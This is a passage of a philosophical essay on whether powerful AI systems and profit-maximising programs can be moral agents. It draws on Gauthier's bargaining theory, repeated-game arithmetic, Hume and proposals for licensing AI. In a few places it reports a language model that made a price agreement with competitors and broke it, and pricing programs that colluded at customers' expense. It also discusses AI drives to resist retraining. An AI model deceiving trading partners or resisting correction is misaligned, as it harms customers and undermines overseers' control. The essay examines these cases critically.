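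Omohundro says these drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he isn't claiming that they are inevitable. A sceptical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), interprets him as describing the kind of AI that already exists. If he were claiming that feeds have these drives, that would indeed be a fantasy. Facebook's ranking program didn't resist when engineers changed its weights in 2018, because it had no representation of its own training. Zuckerberg later refused a wider correction if it would reduce interactions too much, so people can protect a program's objective even when the program can't. A language model can at least read about a plan to retrain it. Whether it would have a reason to object depends on whether it has a stable objective, which is uncertain.

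### Gauthier's bargain

Behaving decently might serve a system's objective even if the system can't question that objective. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have a reason to be moral, without assuming that they care about one another.

Suppose two traders meet once. If both keep their agreement, each gains 3. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. Each trader gains more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two ordinary maximisers end up with 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

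Gauthier's solution is to choose a disposition rather than a single act. His "constrained maximiser" keeps fair agreements with people she expects to do the same, but not with cheats. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest gains available in dealings with similar people, and that once someone has it, it is rational to act on it.

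The agreements also have to be fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier required that nobody come to the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. The terms should then minimise the largest concession anyone makes, relative to what they could have hoped for.

The obvious objection is that seeming trustworthy may pay as well as being trustworthy, or better. Let $p$ be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and $q$ the chance that one of them takes a pretender for a fellow cooperator. To keep the sum simple, assume that everyone else is a constrained maximiser and that when recognition fails, both sides cheat. A sincere newcomer does better than a pretender if

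$$3p + 1(1-p) > 5q + 1(1-q)$$

which simplifies to $p > 2q$. Honest people must be recognised more than twice as often as pretenders get away with it. If pretenders succeed 40% of the time, honest people need a success rate above 80%, and if pretenders succeed more than half the time, honesty can't win at all.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and for limits on how well people can read each other. He still found it defective as an account of strategic choice, because it can be said to work only for one actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above has the same weakness, since it holds everyone else's disposition fixed. If the others were choosing too, each would also consider whether they would gain by pretending.

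Language models could worsen the problem of pretence because they are good at sounding sincere. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price agreement to its competitors and broke it as soon as they accepted. But people can inspect a program in ways they can't inspect each other. A company could publish the code of its pricing program, and a trading partner could run a copy to test whether it honours its agreements. If the program could not tell a test from a real deal, such tests would raise $p$ and lower $q$.

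*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) also criticises Gauthier for never specifying how a maximiser could bind its own future choices. Engineers can bind a program by writing a constraint into it, such as a rule to be honest. But then the engineers are the ones who have found a reason to be honest, and the program would equally follow a rule to be dishonest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier stopped treating the parties as maximisers in 2013 and described them instead as rational cooperators, who reject any outcome if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. They then compare the share of its possible gain that each party would get, and choose the outcome in which the smallest share is as large as possible. If a large firm could gain at most £100 from a deal and a small one at most £20, and every £5 for the large firm costs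 the small one £1, they settle on £50 and £10, half of what each could have gained.

Gauthier's revised view may be a better account of reasonable people, but it is less useful for showing that a maximiser has reason to act morally. It describes a different kind of agent, so it doesn't explain why a firm that only maximises profit should accept £50 if it could get £80.

Even if the original argument worked, a maximiser that broke a fair agreement would have reason to regret a mistake but no reason to feel guilty. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood raises this objection to theories like Gauthier's. Gauthier's defenders can reply that the agreement's terms already take account of other people's interests, and that people who live by such terms come to care about them. That is plausible for people, who form attachments without meaning to, but a system designed to pursue profit need not change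 in that way.

### When dealings repeat, and when one side can walk away

Repeated dealings give even an ordinary maximiser a reason to keep its word, without any change of disposition. Suppose a supermarket chain buys carrots from a farm every month. Let $R$ be what a party gains in a month when both keep the deal, $T$ what it gains in the month when it cheats, and $P$ what it gets in each month after the deal breaks down. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on next month's gain compared with this month's. If the other side stops dealing with a cheat for good, keeping the deal is worth

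$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

and cheating now is worth

$$T + \delta P + \delta^2 P + \dots = T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ and rearranging shows that keeping the deal is at least as good if

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With the traders' payoffs of $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A chain that gives next month a weight of 0.7 therefore pays the farmer.

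Now suppose the chain grows until it has hundreds of suppliers. If this farmer stops delivering, the chain can buy elsewhere at little cost, so its $P$ rises to 2.5 and its threshold to 2/2.5, or 0.8. Its weight on the future is still 0.7, so it now does better to cheat. If it can replace her at no cost, $P$ equals $R$ and the threshold is 1, so no weight below 1 gives it enough reason to keep the deal. Her own $P$ hasn't changed, so she has as much reason as before to keep her side.

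A patient company needs to be very powerful before this matters. If $\delta$ is 0.99, which is more realistic for monthly deliveries, the chain does better by keeping its word until $P$ reaches about 2.98. But a platform with a hundred million users has roughly that much power over each of them, because losing one user would barely affect it. It would lose much more if many left together. Likewise, if all the suppliers stopped delivering when the chain cheated one of them, $P$ would fall back towards 1.

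Fines can help, but they have to be larger when the gap in power is greatest. Suppose a court always fines a cheat 1, so that $T$ falls from 5 to 4. With $P$ at 2.5, the threshold drops from 0.8 to about 0.67, which is enough to keep the chain honest at a weight of 0.7. With $P$ at 3, the threshold stays at 1, because the chain loses nothing if the farmer leaves and still gains by cheating. In that case, the fine has to take away the whole gain of 2 before the chain stops preferring to cheat.

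Meeting the condition doesn't make an agreement moral, because the people it harms are often not parties to it. For example, the pricing programs that learned to punish undercutting kept prices high at their customers' expense.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume described the extreme case in the eighteenth century, in *Of Justice*. He imagined creatures who lived among us and could reason, but were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us, and that they could own nothing without our permission. Hume believed that rules of justice exist because they are useful to society, and he thought they would have no use between such unequal parties.

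*Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, points out that these creatures are rational, so they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position. But their resentment has no consequences for anyone else. In the repeated deal, they are like suppliers whom the chain can replace at no cost.

Hume knew that people in power exaggerate such differences. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas had "tempted us to imagine" a gap like the one between humans and animals, and that Europeans had then thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. On his own theory, this inhumanity was wrong whether or not the victims could fight back.

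The powerful people Hume describes have two reasons for restraint: they need the cooperation of their equals, and they can pity those who are weaker. A pure profit-maximiser has only a version of the first. When the people it deals with can't retaliate, leave or get someone else to act for them, a theory that bases morality on self-interest gives it no reason to treat them gently. This is a serious limit on any such theory, because it leaves out the people who most need protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the same objection has been made to Gauthier's theory on behalf of severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

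One reply is that those who can bargain may insist on protection for those who can't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she also recognises duties to his dog, Rosko. Similarly, a child who uses Instagram has almost no power over Meta, but in 2026 attorneys general from 52 states and territories obtained limits on how long children could spend there. But such protection depends on what the stronger parties happen to care about, and Rosko would have none if Bob didn't care about him.

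### Three claims about power

The saying that great power brings great responsibility could mean that power makes its holder a moral agent, that it increases the duties of holders who are already moral agents, or that it gives society a reason to demand that its holders be moral agents. People who agree with one of these claims often assume another without arguing for it.

Power does not make anything a moral agent. If a company copies its feed algorithm from a thousand phones to a billion, the algorithm becomes far more powerful but still performs the same computation. Likewise, a king who loses his throne can still tell right from wrong. Controlling more things only helps an agent that can already judge what to do with them. This answers the best argument for a connection, which is that responsibility requires control and powerful agents control more.

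Power might encourage moral agency indirectly. Parents give a teenager a house key partly in the hope that she will become responsible enough to have one. List and Pettit have defended a similar "developmental rationale" for holding groups responsible. That rationale makes sense for a company, because its directors can set up an ethics committee after a scandal, but not for a feed with a fixed objective, which can't learn to question that objective by having more users. The arithmetic of the repeated deal also suggests that power can remove one of a self-interested maximiser's reasons to behave well.

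The claim that power increases a moral agent's duties is much more plausible. A surgeon on a plane may have to help a sick passenger when others need only stay out of the way. Everyone may have the same duty to help where they can, and the surgeon can do more, so the powerful needn't have a special duty. Under Learned Hand's formula, Meta's managers likewise must take greater precautions as the number of young users grows.

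Power over people who can't easily leave may also create other kinds of duties, such as explaining decisions to them and hearing their complaints. A water company that raises my bill should explain why, whereas a restaurant needn't explain its menu, because I can eat elsewhere. A strict follower of Gauthier might reply that the stronger party owes less, since it gains less from an agreement. But most of us think a guardian owes more to a helpless ward than to a neighbour, which seems to be a reason to doubt that self-interested agreement is the whole of morality.

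It is harder to say whether society has reason to demand moral agency from a powerful system. The people it affects want to be treated well, and a moral agent may treat them badly. Most tyrants have been moral agents, which is why we condemn them. A simple program that reliably finds tumours may serve patients better than an arrogant doctor. But if a powerful system is a moral agent, people can give it moral reasons and blame it if it ignores them. It may also cope better with situations that no rule covers.

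Society also has good reason to set conditions before a system gains great power, because threats and fines have less effect once the system is hard to replace or switch off. The robot accepted a new goal only when its owner could credibly threaten to switch it off, and the chain paid the farmer only while losing her mattered. But it isn't obvious that one of those conditions should be that the system itself is a moral agent.

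### A licence for powerful systems

List proposes such conditions. He argues that regulators should let powerful companies and other organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. He relaxes this requirement for AI, proposing that regulators permit an autonomous system in such a setting only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, would be fit to be held responsible for what it does.

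To hold a licence, a system or its representatives might need assets, guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation. List leaves it to society to decide which settings count as high-stakes. His examples include medicine, finance, driverless cars and weapons, but he thinks a robot floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel raises no new kind of risk. He also describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's sensor data and internal state so investigators could reconstruct its decisions, as they do after a plane crash.

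The aim of licensing is to stop people from handing risky decisions to a program and escaping blame because "the algorithm did it". Social media feeds would test this approach because their stakes can grow after release. Few people would have called a list of friends' photographs high-stakes in 2009, yet a few years later most people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook. A regulator would have to review licences as systems spread, or it might notice the stakes only after people had been hurt.

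*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, argues that the condition is too demanding. Engineers may never build a moral agent, and people could die while waiting for one. Suppose doctors miss 50 cancers in every thousand and a program misses 30. If a regulator bans the program because it can't make moral judgements, 20 people in every thousand lose an early diagnosis. Regulators can test such a program, monitor it and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, without asking whether it understands right and wrong.

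That is a good argument against requiring every medical program to be a moral agent, but List doesn't require this. He would allow the program if a representative answered for it. The reply to List rejects this alternative as well, for three main reasons:

- By hypothesis, no human is fully responsible for the harm, so making someone fully liable treats that person unfairly. The harms from a weapon or a hospital system could also be much larger than those that strict liability usually covers.
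- Nobody is the obvious person to choose. Some members of a company have agreed to answer for it, but the programmers of a system that keeps learning lose touch with it after the sale, and a hospital can't catch every change.
- If the company that makes the program takes on the liability, this is ordinary corporate responsibility, and AI needs no principle of its own.

The charge of unfairness is strong if the representative has to accept blame, because nobody should have to feel guilty for a harm they took every care to avoid. It is weaker if the representative only has to pay. A company that sells the cancer program for profit, knowing the terms in advance, can include the expected compensation in its price. The reply's answer to this kind of argument is that somebody must first be suitable for the role. The seller seems suitable enough, since it chose to sell and keeps the profit. That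 concedes the third point, but it doesn't defeat the proposal, because familiar corporate liability may be just what a new kind of system needs.

The reply prefers no-fault insurance, at least in medicine. A common fund would compensate every patient whom the program harmed, and nobody would have to answer for harms that weren't their fault. This is better for patients than a long trial. But if every developer pays the same premium, careless ones save money by skipping tests. The fund could charge more to developers whose programs do more harm, which would restore part of the incentive that strict liability provides. The fund would also work less well for a feed, because lost sleep is harder to prove than a missed tumour.

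List's alternative has a weakness that the reply doesn't discuss. The legal representative of a program that maximises profit will often be a company that largely does so too. Even within Friedman's limits, such a company could pay every claim on time and still treat the harm as a cost. Because List requires representatives to be fit to be held responsible, a regulator applying his test would have to check more than the company's insurance and ask whether its ethics committee could really stop a profitable product.

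### Asking how to treat a machine

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) think philosophers should ask how far to include machines in human practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. They want this question to replace the debate over what makes something a moral agent and whether machines qualify.

Some critics have two main complaints about the debate over whether machines can be moral agents. They say that participants often mean different things by "moral agent". Some think a machine could do wrong without deserving blame, while others think that whatever can do wrong can deserve blame, so some of their disagreements are only apparent. They also say that the debate gives little practical help, because we can't observe anyone else's experiences directly and we judge whether other people are moral agents by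 what they say and do. If a machine said and did all the same things, even someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness would have a practical reason to treat it as if it were conscious.

The answer would then depend on ethical considerations, such as how valuable the machine's work is, whom it might harm and how treating it as a partner would affect human relationships. Behdadi and Munthe mention a comparison with dogs bred and trained for particular tasks, but suggest that a growing child might be a better comparison for very advanced machines. A parent deciding whether to let a ten-year-old walk to school considers the road, the child and what would happen if something went wrong, without first needing a theory of agency.

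This approach is useful because holding someone responsible involves several practices, and they needn't go together:

| Practice | What it needs in order to make sense |
|---|---|
| Compensating victims | someone able to pay, and a fair reason to charge them |
| Correcting or switching off a system | someone who notices the fault and can reach the controls |
| Giving a system moral reasons | the reasons change what it does |
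| Resenting or punishing a system | disputed; perhaps the capacity to feel or care |

A regulator can already arrange for people harmed by a social media feed to be compensated, and for the feed to be corrected, without taking a view on whether it has a mind. Similarly, if a language model that runs a shop fixes prices less often when told that price-fixing is wrong, the shop's owner has a reason to keep telling it so, whether or not it has an inner life.

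But the table also shows that we still have to ask what machines are. Arguing with a feed is pointless because of what a feed is, and whether punishing a language model would be cruel, just or silly depends on what a language model is. Behdadi and Munthe's proposal breaks the old question into smaller ones, some of which are easier to test, but it leaves open the hardest one, which is whether anything without feelings can deserve blame.

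They also think their own approach faces what they call the demarcation problem. A test strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who ought to be included, and loosening it to include them may let in some machines. For example, if we blamed machines simply because doing so was socially useful, we would have to explain why we don't blame infants or people with severe intellectual disabilities whenever that would be useful.

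The problem is less severe if we use a separate test for each practice. A two-year-old can't sign a contract or deserve blame for breaking one, but it is still wrong to hit her. A rule that stops the chess robot from signing contracts can also stop her without harming her, as long as nobody uses it to decide who may be hit.
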